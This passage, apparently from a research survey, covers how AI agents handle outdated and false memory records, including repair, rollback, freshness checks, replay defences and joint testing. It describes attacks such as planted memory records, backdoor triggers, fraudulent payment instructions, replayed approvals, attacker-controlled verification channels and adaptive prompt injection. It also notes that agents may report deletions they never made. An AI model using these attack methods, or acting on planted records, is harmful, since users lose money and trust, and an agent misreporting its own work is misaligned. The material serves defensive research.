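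PACMI made all three of its errors after it had recognised the outdated assumption. One answer, for example, correctly rejected London as the user's current home but did not mention San Francisco, where the user now lives.

The test also gave PACMI the correct links, which a working agent would have to record or infer. Every record linked to an outdated one was affected, so the test couldn't show whether PACMI demotes too many records. Its rule for claims with several lines of support suggests that it might. If the old memory and an independent email both support a claim, and the memory is found to be outdated, PACMI marks the claim for checking, whereas Doyle's program would keep it.

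### Withdrawing first and rebuilding afterwards

A demoted summary may still contain useful information from other sources. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) describes a simple repair that withdraws every summary that drew on a deleted record and rebuilds it from the remaining sources. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, extend this to cached tool results and learned procedures. Their system first hides everything that depends on the bad record, so the agent can't use it during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can and makes an item available again only if the item passes a check and everything it depends on has also been repaired.

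Rebuilding takes work, so the system chooses which items to rebuild. Each item has a value *w* and takes an amount of work *c* to rebuild. It contributes *w* − λ*c*, where λ sets how much the work counts against the value. Suppose λ is 0.3, a supplier summary has value 1 and takes 5 units of work, and an ordering plan that needs the summary has value 6 and takes 4. The summary alone contributes −0.5, but the plan contributes 4.8, so the system rebuilds both for a total of 4.3. It finds the best selection with a minimum cut, the method RADAR uses to select pages.

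In tests of six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, 70% to 94% of the affected items remained available after a source was deleted, corrected or replaced. With MemoRepair, 0% remained available, but that follows from its design, because it hides everything the links reach and the test supplied complete links.

Of the items it had a way to repair, it restored 45% on one test and 33% on another after a correction, but only 22% and 5% after a deletion. A correction supplies a new value to rebuild from, while a deletion often removes an input the derived item needs. An agent told that the supplier is A can therefore repair more than one told only that B is wrong.

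All of this depends on links that are hard to get right. Suppose an agent has ten notes in its prompt when it writes a summary. It could link the summary to all ten, but then discarding one bad note would withdraw the whole summary. If it links only the notes it thinks it used, it may leave out the one that misled it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the reliability of spreading changes through such links as an open question.

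### Planted records survive ordinary use

Correcting an agent may not help for long if a planted record stays in its memory. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested agents with a planted rule in memory about which tools to use. While the rule remained there, explicit correction failed with all three models in both agent frameworks. A correction in the conversation doesn't remove the record, so the next search can retrieve it again.

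Routine maintenance doesn't reliably remove planted records either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*MemPoison*, 2026) planted a record and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the memory system merged, updated or forgot records. The attack still succeeded 90% to 96% of the time. Merging did more harm to the agent's ordinary work than to the attack. Between 10 and 40 rounds, accuracy on harmless questions fell from 93% to 81%, while attack success fell from 96% to 92%.

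Deleting the right record works. A different study with the same name, *MemPoison* (2026), deleted the planted record and repeated the search. At each of three difficulty levels, more than 90% of the answers that had followed the record returned to normal. The experimenters knew which record to delete, but an agent's owner usually has to find it.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, look for planted records by checking how records respond to small disturbances, then suppress the suspicious ones. This reduced the success of backdoor attacks by more than 95%. In these attacks, a planted record takes effect only when a certain trigger appears.

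### Removing bad records without losing good ones

A repair can also go too far and remove good records. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 310 cases to measure whether repairs remove too little or too much. In one case, a supplier's document contains an attacker's payment instruction, marked as valid only until 30 June. The agent reads the document in May and stores the instruction without its end date. On 13 July, it follows the stored instruction and sends a payment to the wrong account.

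After planting a record, the experimenters asked the agent to clean up its memory, without saying which record was bad. They then inspected the memory store directly, because an agent may report a deletion it never made. They tested 24 combinations of agent framework, memory store and model.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of the cases where it had entered the store. They kept all the required good records in 62.5% of cases and did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, the agent removed the planted content but lost something it should have kept, which would still pass a test that checked only for removal.

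The success of the repair depended heavily on the framework around the model. With the same model and memory store, GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the repair succeeded fully in 93% of cases in one framework and 24% in another. A developer therefore can't rely on a repair score measured for the memory store alone.

These figures describe an early clean-up. Chen and colleagues started the repair from the store as it was just after the attack, before the agent had used the planted record in later tasks. After a month of use, there could be many more summaries and plans to find.

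### Quarantine for mixed entries

Some entries contain both good and bad information. A note might contain A's correct delivery day, Tuesday, along with a planted instruction to send invoices to a new account. Deleting the whole note removes the instruction but also loses the delivery day.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested seven clean-up procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. The score combined the share of planted entries removed with the usefulness of what remained, and fell if removed entries came back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both scored 0. Removing every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64, while a set of detectors for suspicious content scored 0.036. Those detectors search for hidden instructions and leaked secrets, so they miss plausible false statements that contain neither.

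No automatic procedure removed the mixed entries without also destroying good information. Munirathinam's recovery tool therefore quarantines suspicious entries from trusted sources, hiding them from searches until a person reviews them. The reviewer could keep the delivery day and discard the payment instruction. Munirathinam built both the tool and the test. The best procedure also relied on source labels that an attacker might be able to forge.

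### Going back to an earlier state

If nobody can tell what a planted record affected, the agent's owner can restore a copy of the memory from before the attack. Suppose the attacker planted a note on 3 June and the owner finds it on 20 June. Restoring the copy from 2 June removes the note and everything derived from it, but it also removes 18 days of good records. With complete links between records and their sources, the owner could remove only the note and the records derived from it.

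Few systems offer either option. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 had any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieval. The 27 include systems that restore stored facts, compensate for a half-finished task, or try to undo an outside effect such as a payment. Restoring the assistant's memory won't recover money it has already sent to B, and Ding and colleagues consider systems that try to undo such outside effects even rarer.

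Rollback can also cause new errors. After a restore, the agent may have no record of a payment it already made and may send a slightly different request, which the bank treats as a new payment. Ding and colleagues recommend keeping a record of irreversible actions outside the state that the rollback restores, so that the agent can look up the earlier result instead of repeating the action.

### When a false update spreads

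The links used to clean up after a bad record can also spread the damage from a false update. If the assistant wrongly accepts that the company has switched to B, it retires the correct note about A and then demotes the delivery times, price comparisons and plans based on that note. If each record supports three others, a false update can reach 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 true records within three steps. An attacker could target the record with the most dependants.

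This danger is an inference from how the links work, and none of the studies described here measured it. The new evidence in PACMI's test is always true, and the changes in the MemoRepair experiments are genuine deletions, corrections and replacements.

The harm from the false update would depend on the design. Under PACMI's rules, a true claim supported by the note about A would lose 0.08 from its search score, and a decision based on that claim would lose 0.22, but both would stay in the store. MemoRepair would withdraw both from use until the system rebuilt them, possibly with B as the supplier. In either system, the signed contract behind the note should remain active, because changes spread only to records further along the links. The contract could still expose the false update, unless the system had also wrongly judged that the notice replaced it.

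If the agent refuses to spread changes and the switch to B is genuine, the same 39 records may stay out of date. Wrongly spreading a change and wrongly withholding one both do more harm when a record has many dependants, so the agent should have stronger evidence before changing such a record. Until it has that evidence, it can mark the dependants as needing verification without replacing their contents, and hold back any order that relies on them.

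### Deleting or marking as invalid

An agent that marks records as invalid can reverse a mistaken cascade. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes Kumiho, a memory system that never changes old versions of a record and uses movable tags to show which version is current. Ordinary searches leave out the retired versions. To undo one false update without undoing later genuine ones, the agent must also store which updates demoted each record. If two updates demoted the same record, withdrawing only one of them shouldn't make the record active again.

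The mark must also distinguish a claim that was once true from one that never was. PACMI gives superseded records a higher score for questions about the past, which is right for a former supplier. But if the assistant marked the fraudster's note as superseded, the note would also score higher when someone asked who the supplier was in June, and the assistant would name B, which never supplied anything. PACMI's code includes another state that removes a record from all searches. This would suit planted notes better, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

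Deletion is still necessary when a person has a legal right to have their data erased, and it must include any records derived from that data. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it removes a message and everything the model derived from it, and reports that this makes the memory less useful. Deleting planted text also removes the evidence an investigator would need to find other records from the same source. An agent's owner can keep that evidence in a separate log that the agent can't search.

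## When to check again before acting

When a page names B and the stored note names A, the purchasing assistant can ask the purchasing office before choosing between them. But a check takes time and money, so an agent can't run one before every step, and even a correct answer may be out of date by the time the order goes out.

### How long a confirmed fact lasts

If a fact has a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that it still holds a time *t* after the last confirmation is

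exp(−*ht*).

Suppose the price of bearings changes at a rate of 0.02 per day, or about once every 50 days. The assistant checks the price, decides 5 days later to order, and sends the order 10 days after that. The price is then 15 days old and still holds with probability exp(−0.02 × 15) = 0.74. If the assistant had checked the price when it decided, the probability would be exp(−0.02 × 10) = 0.82, which is the highest that any search up to that point could achieve.

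Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, describe a limit they call the freshness ceiling. They date six events in a decision: someone writes the evidence, and the agent last verifies it, decides, reaches the deadline for changing its decision, acts, and sees the outcome. A better search shortens only the gap between verifying and deciding. The task sets the gap between deciding and acting. If the decision becomes wrong during that second gap, the agent can correct it only with information that arrives before the revision deadline.

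The ceiling drops quickly when a decision depends on several facts. If the facts change independently, their hazard rates add up, so an order that depends on five facts that each change as often as the bearing price has a ceiling of exp(−0.02 × 5 × 10) = 0.37 after ten days. A supplier's name changes only 0.2 times a year, so its ceiling after ten days is still 0.995. These calculations assume constant rates and independent changes, which is a simplification because contracts end on known dates and prices often change together.

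An agent can also check again immediately before acting. On a live web page, even a few seconds between checking and acting can matter. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents and found that pages could change while the model was still choosing its next click. For example, a price might go up while the "confirm" button stays in place. Their remedy records page changes while the model plans and cancels the click if any of them could affect it. This shortens the gap between checking and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

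The gap between checking and acting is harder to close for agents that use other kinds of tools. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) combined three defences in *Mind the Gap* and reduced such vulnerabilities only from 12% to 8%.

### News that arrives after the decision

An agent can record what each decision depends on and watch for relevant news instead of repeating every check. Merimi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity grid operator announces emergency works at a substation that supplies the restaurant's district. The restaurant will therefore have to close, but the notice names neither the restaurant nor the district.

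One system, called a decision ledger, stores the chosen option, the alternatives, the evidence, the time of the action and the revision deadline for each decision. It also stores background facts that the assistant came across while deciding, such as which substation supplies the district. The ledger sends each news item to the three open decisions that match it best. At a decision's revision deadline, the model rereads the decision if it has received any news, and keeps or changes it.

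The final accuracy then depends on two things, routing and judgment:

accuracy = (1 − π)*K* + π[ρ*S* + (1 − ρ)*L*].

Here π is the share of decisions that should change, and ρ, the routing part, is the chance that the decisive news reaches the decision it affects. The other three describe the model's judgment. *K* is the chance that it keeps a decision that should stand, *S* is the chance that it switches when the decisive news has arrived, and *L* is the chance that it switches without that news.

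Merimi and colleagues tested this on invented decisions and notices. In two streams, the news names the chosen option or something its description mentions. In the harder one, 48 of 75 decisions should change. Every decision started out right, and without routing no model saw any later news. Only the 27 decisions that should not change therefore stayed right, an accuracy of 36%.

A router that searched only for the option's name delivered 56% of the decisive notices. The formula predicts that a model with perfect judgment would then score 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.56 = 72%, and the three models scored 72% to 73%. An ordinary keyword search over the text of each decision delivered all the decisive notices, which raised accuracy to 97.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Sending every notice to every decision worked about as well for these two models (96% and 100%) but used four times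 as much text.

Keyword search does worse when the news refers to a decision indirectly, as the substation notice does. For such cases, the model writes three to eight "watch conditions" when it makes a decision, describing events that would spoil the plan. The router searches these as well. The next table covers 128 decisions, half of which should change. Misleading notices concern something mentioned in the background facts but irrelevant to the plan.

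| Text the router searches | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered, of 96 | Accuracy: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accuracy: Qwen3 235B | Accuracy: Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Decision and all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Decision and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |

Claude did about equally well whether it had all the background facts or the watch conditions. The watch conditions helped the weaker models more, because almost any news about the chosen option could make them abandon a good decision. When the related event ended before the activity began, Qwen3 235B and Ministral 8B abandoned the decision every time, while Claude never did.

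Once a decisive notice arrived, these models switched in 91% to 100% of cases. All the decisive notices were true, and the ledger treats the news it delivers as trustworthy. The study did not test false notices, but they would probably change decisions about as often, since their text could be identical. If so, better routing also helps an attacker, who needs only to announce a false power cut for the right district and time. Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying sources and asking the user to confirm important changes. A developer could do this by having a matching notice trigger a check instead of a change.

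### Refreshing on a schedule

For the many facts that never appear in a news feed, an agent can reread its sources at regular intervals. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) studied this in *ChurnBench* with a simulated company whose software licences, staff, prices and contracts changed from day to day. They logged every change, so they could work out the correct answer to a question for any date. They counted a wrong answer as a freshness error only if it had been correct when the system last fetched the data.

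The system kept a local copy of the data, refreshing licence assignments and staff status every day, prices every week and contract terms every 30 days. On 180 questions, it made 7 freshness errors when the copy was first built 1 day earlier, and 4 each when it was first built 14 and 28 days earlier. The copy's age made no clear difference because the schedule kept renewing its contents.

Without the schedule, errors at 28 days rose from 4 to 45, and overall accuracy fell from 65.0% to 36.7%. At 1 day, there were 7 errors with or without the schedule. Of the 45 errors, 20 concerned prices, 15 staff status and 10 licence assignments. Contract terms caused none, even though they were 29 days old, because they rarely changed.

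Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. The survival formula gives the same result. If an agent refreshes a fact every *w* days, the chance that its copy is out of date at a random moment is about *hw*/2, when that number is small. For the bearing price, this chance is about 7% with a weekly refresh and 1% with a daily one. For a supplier's name, a refresh every 36 days keeps it within 1%. An agent that refreshes both on the same schedule checks either the supplier too often or the price too rarely.

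The study used one model and synthetic data, and the 14-day run had different model settings from the other two. Scheduled refreshes also reread the same source, so if an attacker edits that source, the next refresh brings in the false value. Refreshing more often only brings it in sooner.

### Noticing a change from failures

An agent can detect some changes only through the failures they cause. Many agents save the result of a long piece of reasoning as a shortcut and reuse it for similar questions. When the facts behind the shortcut change, it starts giving wrong answers. Agents often decide whether to trust a shortcut by counting its successes and failures, but *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows that these counts can take thousands of uses to reveal a change.

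Suppose a counter scores a shortcut by adding 1 for each success and subtracting 1 for each failure. The shortcut used to fail 5% of the time and now fails 25% of the time. It still succeeds more often than it fails, so its score rises by half a point per use on average and may never fall low enough for the shortcut to be dropped.

A likelihood-ratio test instead compares how probable each outcome is for a stale shortcut and for a healthy one. A failure is 0.25/0.05 = 5 times as probable if the shortcut is stale, while a success is only 0.75/0.95 = 0.79 times as probable. On a logarithmic scale, one failure counts about as much as seven successes, so the test adds 7 to a suspicion score for each failure and subtracts 1 for each success. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of successes can't build up a negative score that offsets later failures. On average, the score tends to fall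 by 0.6 per use while the shortcut is healthy and rise by 1 per use once it is stale. The agent retires the shortcut when the score passes a threshold.

Zhou and colleagues compared the rules on 156 shortcuts that had gone stale after edits to a database. The likelihood-ratio test retired them after an average of 67 uses, compared with about 4,000 for two counters modelled on existing agent systems. At the end of the run, 2% of the stale shortcuts were still in use under the test and about half under the counters.

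The test's advantage over the counters was smaller with real historical changes from Wikidata, where a typical change affected only a few percent of a shortcut's answers. The test left 37% of stale shortcuts in use, and the counters left 84%. The full method, which also checks that each new shortcut works before using it, was 3.5 points less accurate than the counters on these data, because a slightly outdated shortcut was often still better than fresh reasoning by the small models in the study (at most 8 billion parameters).

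The test also needs a reliable way to check whether each answer was right. Zhou and colleagues used database queries and program tests. The purchasing assistant may learn that a supplier was wrong only when the goods fail to arrive, so it can't wait for several failures.

### Agents often check the wrong things

A model may not judge well when to check again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which an agent had looked something up and the user returned to the topic after a short or long delay. They asked people whether the agent should look again, and kept the cases where they clearly agreed with each other. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65% for matching these judgments, where random guessing would score 50%. Changing the prompt helped most models only a little, while training on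 such cases was more promising. Newer models may do better.

Knowing which fact to check is a separate problem. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes from earlier work and let them look up the source records of only two. In one scenario, one note is a warning against a cheap vendor because of unreliable deliveries. Two later quarters of delivery data show that the warning is no longer justified, and an agent would see this if it looked up the note's source.

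In the main runs, the agents checked the critical record about 20% of the time and followed the outdated note in about 75% of episodes. With the cheap vendor, they chose what the current data supported in 36 of 150 episodes. That number rose to 146 when Nakayashiki redirected one of their two checks to the warning. Across six runs, the same redirection improved results by 61 to 81 percentage points. The redirection made almost no difference when the original restriction was still valid, so the agents weren't simply learning to ignore restrictions.

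An agent doesn't know in advance which note is outdated. Showing agents the date of the newest source record did not noticeably change what they checked. A one-sentence rule did change it, and improved decisions by 89 points. The rule told agents to favor checking notes that state a limit on something they were considering. It suited that test, where the outdated note restricted the most tempting action. An attacker might be able to use up an agent's checks by planting harmless restrictions, but the study did not test this.

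The memory system can also enforce the check. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory for coding agents, refuses any query that depends on a stale fact until it has derived the fact again. It refuses rather than warns because the agent might ignore a warning and use the answer. For the purchasing assistant, refusal would be safer than a warning, but it could delay every order whenever a minor detail changed.

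### An old answer presented as a new one

A check can fail even if the answer is authentic. Suppose the assistant asks a database about supplier B on 1 June and gets the answer "approved for payment". On 20 June, the company withdraws the approval. On 25 June, the assistant asks again, but a faulty cache or an attacker returns the answer from 1 June. This is called replay, and a test for tampering would not detect it because nobody has altered the answer.

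*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang et al., 2026) tests replay on 19 kinds of task, including email, payments and file sharing. In the main experiment, the agent received a genuine result from a different task. It carried out a wrong action in 65% of runs, averaged over eight models and three agent frameworks. The choice of model mattered most, with averages ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

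Replaying an outdated result about the right object made agents fail even more often. In a file-sharing task, 22 of 24 combinations of model and framework failed every time. Across all tasks and types of replay, GPT-5.5 failed in 98.9% of runs.

These rates may overstate the danger in ordinary use. In an example from Zhi and colleagues, the user tells the agent that it may act on an approval already visible in the session if the new check is still running. That instruction makes the mistake more likely, although a careful agent should still notice that the approval is for another file.

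Warnings in the prompt helped only partly. When a replayed result was very old, adding fields for its age and version lowered GPT-5.5's error rate from 100% to 60%. Telling the model outright that the authorization had been revoked lowered it to 20%. Resisting planted instructions also didn't ensure that a model would reject replayed results. DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored every planted instruction in two of the tasks but acted on every replayed result.

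Three checks outside the model worked better.

| Check | How it works | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | The system delivers a result only if it belongs to the request now waiting for an answer. | A result from another task or an earlier call never reaches the model. |
| Single-use ticket | Each action that changes something needs an unused ticket issued for the same session. | The model may read an old approval but can't act on it or use one approval twice. |
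| State epoch | Each record has a counter that goes up when the record changes, and the system compares the result's number with the current one. | The model may read an outdated result, but the system rejects any action that relies on it. |

In tests with GPT-5.5 on email and file sharing, each check reduced errors to zero without blocking any legitimate action. A simpler rule that compared only object names stopped results about the wrong file. However, it let the agent repeat a completed action, because an approval for the right file passes no matter how many times the agent uses it.

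State epochs only work if the company's own systems record the change. If B goes bankrupt and nobody updates the database, the counter stays the same and the old approval still looks current. None of these checks shows that an answer was true in the first place, because a compromised database can return a new but false answer with the correct call identifier.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to stored notes in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, using the example of a 60-day-old shipping address that an agent could use to send printed documents or something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but only the valuable parcel justifies a check.

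They also allow the agent to decline the action altogether. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong and declining costs $20. A check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time. Applying their formula gives three ranges:

- If a misdirected parcel would cost less than $40, the agent should send it without checking.
- Between $40 and about $3,240, it should check and send the parcel only if the check confirms the address.
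- Above that, it should decline without checking. Even after a confirmation, the address has a 0.6% chance of being wrong, and at these stakes checking costs more on average than declining outright.

In simulated phone tasks, a system based on this principle spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. Running every available check still left 24% of cases ending in a harmful action. The option to decline mattered because the test included facts that no tool could confirm and checks that sometimes gave wrong answers.

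The system did less well on a second set of tasks, where Wang and colleagues used only part of it. It spent 21% less on checks than the fixed policy, but it completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for the fixed policy, and 7.9% of cases still ended in a harmful action. The method also needs a number for how much harm each mistake would do, which a developer often has to supply by hand.

For the purchasing assistant, let *X* be the average loss from keeping A and *Y* the average loss from accepting B. Suppose a check costs *c* and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever supplier is correct. An agent that follows the check then loses *e*(*X* + *Y*) on average from wrong answers, so the check is worth its cost if

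*c* < min(*X*, *Y*) − *e*(*X* + *Y*).

In the earlier $5,000 prepayment example, *X* was about $130 and *Y* about $1,770. A check that is wrong 1% of the time is worth up to about $110, so the assistant should call the purchasing office. A check that is wrong 10% of the time is worth nothing, because the assistant would keep A whatever the answer. Even if the check confirmed B, the chance that B is correct would rise only to 94%, below the 96% threshold for accepting the change.

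### The attacker must not control the check

The calculation assumes that errors in the check don't depend on the page that prompted it. If an attacker put B on the page along with a phone number, and the assistant calls that number, the attacker answers and confirms B. The call then adds no evidence, however reliable it seems.

A check can do more harm than good even if attackers control only some of its answers. With the same costs, suppose a checking channel is free and makes no honest mistakes, but attackers can make it confirm some false reports. If it confirms more than about 7% of false reports, following it is worse on average than keeping A without checking.

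A second check by the same agent may not be independent. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a procedure in which a second run of the agent receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and checks it against the source data with a new tool call. Seeing the first answer can focus the check, but it can also bias the second run towards agreeing. Hiding the first answer won't help if both runs query the same corrupted tool.

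Cryptographic signatures have a similar limit. The *MutMem-V2* system uses them to verify who changed an agent's memory, but the reviewer has to get the expected key fingerprint through an outside channel. *MutMem-V2* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker who replaces both the evidence and every outside reference can present a false history in which everything matches.

The purchasing assistant should decide in advance how it will check a suspicious page. It could keep the purchasing office's phone number from the signed contract in a record that web pages and ordinary tools can't change. If it has no trusted way to check and the order is large, it should hold the order and ask a person.

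## Testing an agent for both failures at once

A single accuracy figure can't show whether the purchasing assistant handles both outdated and false evidence. Suppose a test contains 95 genuine updates and 5 false ones. An assistant that always accepts the newest item scores 95%, even though it gets every false update wrong. On a test with equal numbers of each, the same assistant scores 50%.

In *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found no widely used test that checks both whether an agent records genuine changes and whether it rejects attacks. They point out that tests of agent memory contain no attacks, so a system that stores everything does well on them. A system that never revises a fact does well on tests of defences against poisoning, because those tests don't check whether the agent still records genuine changes.

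### Change with and without evidence

Some studies of how models respond to users already score two kinds of opinion change separately. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, where a user changes their mind because of new evidence, from drift, where the user's opinion shifts only because the model keeps nudging them. The test has 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. After each session, the model estimates the user's views as numbers between −1 and 1.

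One of their scores, the Evidence Sensitivity Index, is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moved by more than 0.15, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. In the supplier example, if *M* is the share of genuine updates the agent misses and *F* is the share of false ones it accepts, the first share would be 1 − *M* and the second *F*. The index would then be 1 − (*F* + *M*), so a rule that uses only the order of arrival scores 0. A developer should still report both shares, because shares of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same index as shares of 0.5 and 0.

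The models in the study are now old. When they could retrieve earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following revisions and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues describe this as a trade-off across all seven models, but the four weakest did worse than Claude on both scores. The drift score is also flawed because its formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's real view. The user's view should not change in these sessions, so the score would be perfect however far the model drifted. BeliefShift scores whether models accept genuine revisions, but it doesn't include an attacker.

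Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often small models gave up a correct answer when a user merely objected, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note. On a fact-checking task, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist objections reduced the rate of abandoned correct answers by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced the rate of corrected wrong answers by about 50 points. Training models both to resist objections and to accept evidence helped, but one of the two rates still got worse on some question sets.

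The objections and the reference notes in that study were worded differently, so a model could tell them apart by style. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, removed this clue by using the same disagreement in both cases and changing only how reliable the prompt said the user was. The stated reliability made almost no difference to how often two models changed their answers. Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer 60% of the time when the user was described as reliable and 54% of the time when the user was described as no better than chance. For a 3-billion-parameter model, both figures were 92%.

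### Building matched pairs

A developer can test the purchasing assistant in the same way, with pairs of cases that differ only in evidence the assistant could check.

1. Give the assistant a correct, dated note that the supplier is A.
2. Write one report that the company has switched to B, and use it word for word in both cases.
3. In the genuine case, make the contract register name B. In the false case, leave A in the register. The assistant sees the register only if it looks there.
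4. Ask for an order, followed by several related tasks, and log what the assistant checks, stores and does.
5. Repeat the pair with a different source, date, number of copies or delay, making the same change to both cases.

An assistant that never opens the register sees identical text in both cases, so it accepts genuine and false updates equally often, and *F* + *M* equals 1 apart from random variation. If the sum is lower than random variation can explain, the assistant must have used the evidence.

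The variations in step 5 show what else influences the assistant. The report can come from an unfamiliar website or a colleague's email, and it can be dated before or after the note. The assistant might see one copy of the page or five, a day or a year after last confirming the supplier. If it accepts both kinds of update more often when it sees more copies, repetition is persuading it without helping it tell the two kinds apart.

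Some pairs should give the assistant no register to check. Holding the order or asking a person may then be right, so these responses need a separate category. The test should also include cases where the company buys from both firms, since an assistant that always replaces the old supplier would get them wrong.

Matched pairs leave out clues that are useful in practice. If most false reports come from unfamiliar websites, an assistant has good reason to be suspicious of them. A second set of cases can use a realistic mix of sources, as long as every source delivers both genuine and false updates.

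*Utility Under Attack* shows what testing for only one failure can miss. Its first experiment labelled only the planted statements as untrusted, so the label identified the false statements. A ranking rule that strongly favoured trusted sources raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 48%. Another experiment had no attack, and the records containing the correct answers were labelled untrusted. The same rule then lowered accuracy from 86% to 4%. The agent nearly always said it didn't know, so the attack success rate would not have revealed the problem.

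Zhao and colleagues ran a test close to this design. They took 78 changes in people's lives, such as a move to another city. In one version of each change, the person reports it. In the other, the same claim arrives in a tool result or a message from someone else, worded as if the person had written it. They tested three ways of managing a memory store, all using the model Qwen3 4B. A-MemGuard is an existing defence that discards retrieved records if they look inconsistent with the others.

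| Memory manager | Correct answers after a genuine change | Runs in which the false record reached the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | 29.5% | 60.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 50.0% | 82.1% |
| Model trained on changes and attacks | 70.5% | 75.6% |

The trained model followed many more genuine changes than the untrained one, but it also let in more false ones. A test limited to genuine changes would have shown only the improvement. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first counts final answers and the second counts records that reached the model, regardless of its answer. A developer should measure both kinds of update at the same point. The memory manager in this test had nothing to look up and could judge a claim only by its source and how the message introduced it.

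### What to record

The main results are the shares of genuine and false updates the agent accepts, for each source and each kind of fact. Combined accuracy figures, such as those from RADAR's dynamic test, don't separate rejected genuine updates from accepted false ones. The number of cases also matters, because an agent that accepts none of 100 false updates could still accept about 3% in a larger sample.

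The next measure is recovery time, counted in steps. After a genuine change, it runs from the first report of the change to the first action that uses the new value. After the agent accepts a false update, it runs until the agent returns to the correct value. Some runs never recover, and an average that leaves them out makes the agent look better than it is. If six runs recover after two steps and four are still wrong after twenty, the average of two steps describes only the six. Reporting the share of all runs that have recovered after 1, 5 and 20 steps avoids this problem.

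An agent can answer correctly even when it has retrieved or stored a bad record. A third measure is therefore contamination of the search results, as in StaleBench. Inspecting the memory store directly, as MemSecBench does, is also useful.

Zhao and colleagues score the answer and the records together. An answer counts only if it is correct and the records passed to the model are up to date, free of attacks, and include all the evidence it needs. A-Mem, which keeps every note, answered 66% of the attacked questions correctly but scored 0 on this measure because planted records reached the model every time. Those records could still mislead it on a later question.

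Finally, the report should state how much money and time the extra checks take and how many questions they put to people, including when nobody is attacking. Small differences in accuracy can be misleading. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested two defences that each screened 2,250 turns of conversation and blocked none of them, so neither could have affected the results. Their average scores still differed from the undefended agent's by 0.7 and 0.8 points, and on one conversation by 6.1 and 9.1 points. What the agent extracts and stores varies from run to run, which can cause differences of this size. A developer should therefore repeat each test with a newly built memory before attributing a change in accuracy to a defence.

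### Clues that give the answer away

A test becomes too easy if the text reveals which statement is outdated. When Yadav removed such a marker from an early version of the MemStrata tests, the comparison systems' accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points. Yadav recommends an unlabelled-data rule, under which the old and current statements differ only in the value that changed, with no words such as "outdated", "legacy" or "new".

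A model may be able to guess from the values alone which one is current. When Yadav's tests required an answer, ordinary RAG gave the outdated value less often for software versions than for other software facts. A higher version number usually means a newer version, so the model could simply choose the higher number. Including some downgrades in the test would make this guess unreliable.

In a joint test, a false update may need to say that the old supplier is outdated, because attackers make this claim. The genuine update should then say the same, so that the claim doesn't give away the answer. The developer can check for remaining clues by trying to predict the right decision from simple features of the text. Zhao and colleagues did this for their training data with word overlap, recency, length and telltale words, and capped the accuracy of these predictions at 55% to 65%.

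In Yadav's data, the later statement is always correct, so an agent using last-write-wins can get full marks if it recognises which statements concern the same fact. A joint test also needs false updates and something the agent can use to identify them.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can also do well in a test because the attacks were written before it existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined a defence that had reduced the attack success rate to 2% on AgentDojo, a test in which tool results contain planted instructions. When the attacker searched for wording to get past the defence, the rate rose to 96%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that tests with fixed attacks overestimated the protection from four kinds of defence.

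Those attacks used instructions, but an attacker who plants false updates can adapt just as well. If an assistant requires two sources, for example, the attacker can write a second page.

A joint test should limit what the attacker can control instead of using a fixed attack text. For example, the attacker may publish any number of web pages but can't edit the company's own contract register. The attacker gets a description of the defence and a set number of attempts on practice cases, and the developer then measures the result on new cases. If the developer changes the defence in response, they need to retest the agent on genuine updates, because stricter rules may now reject them.

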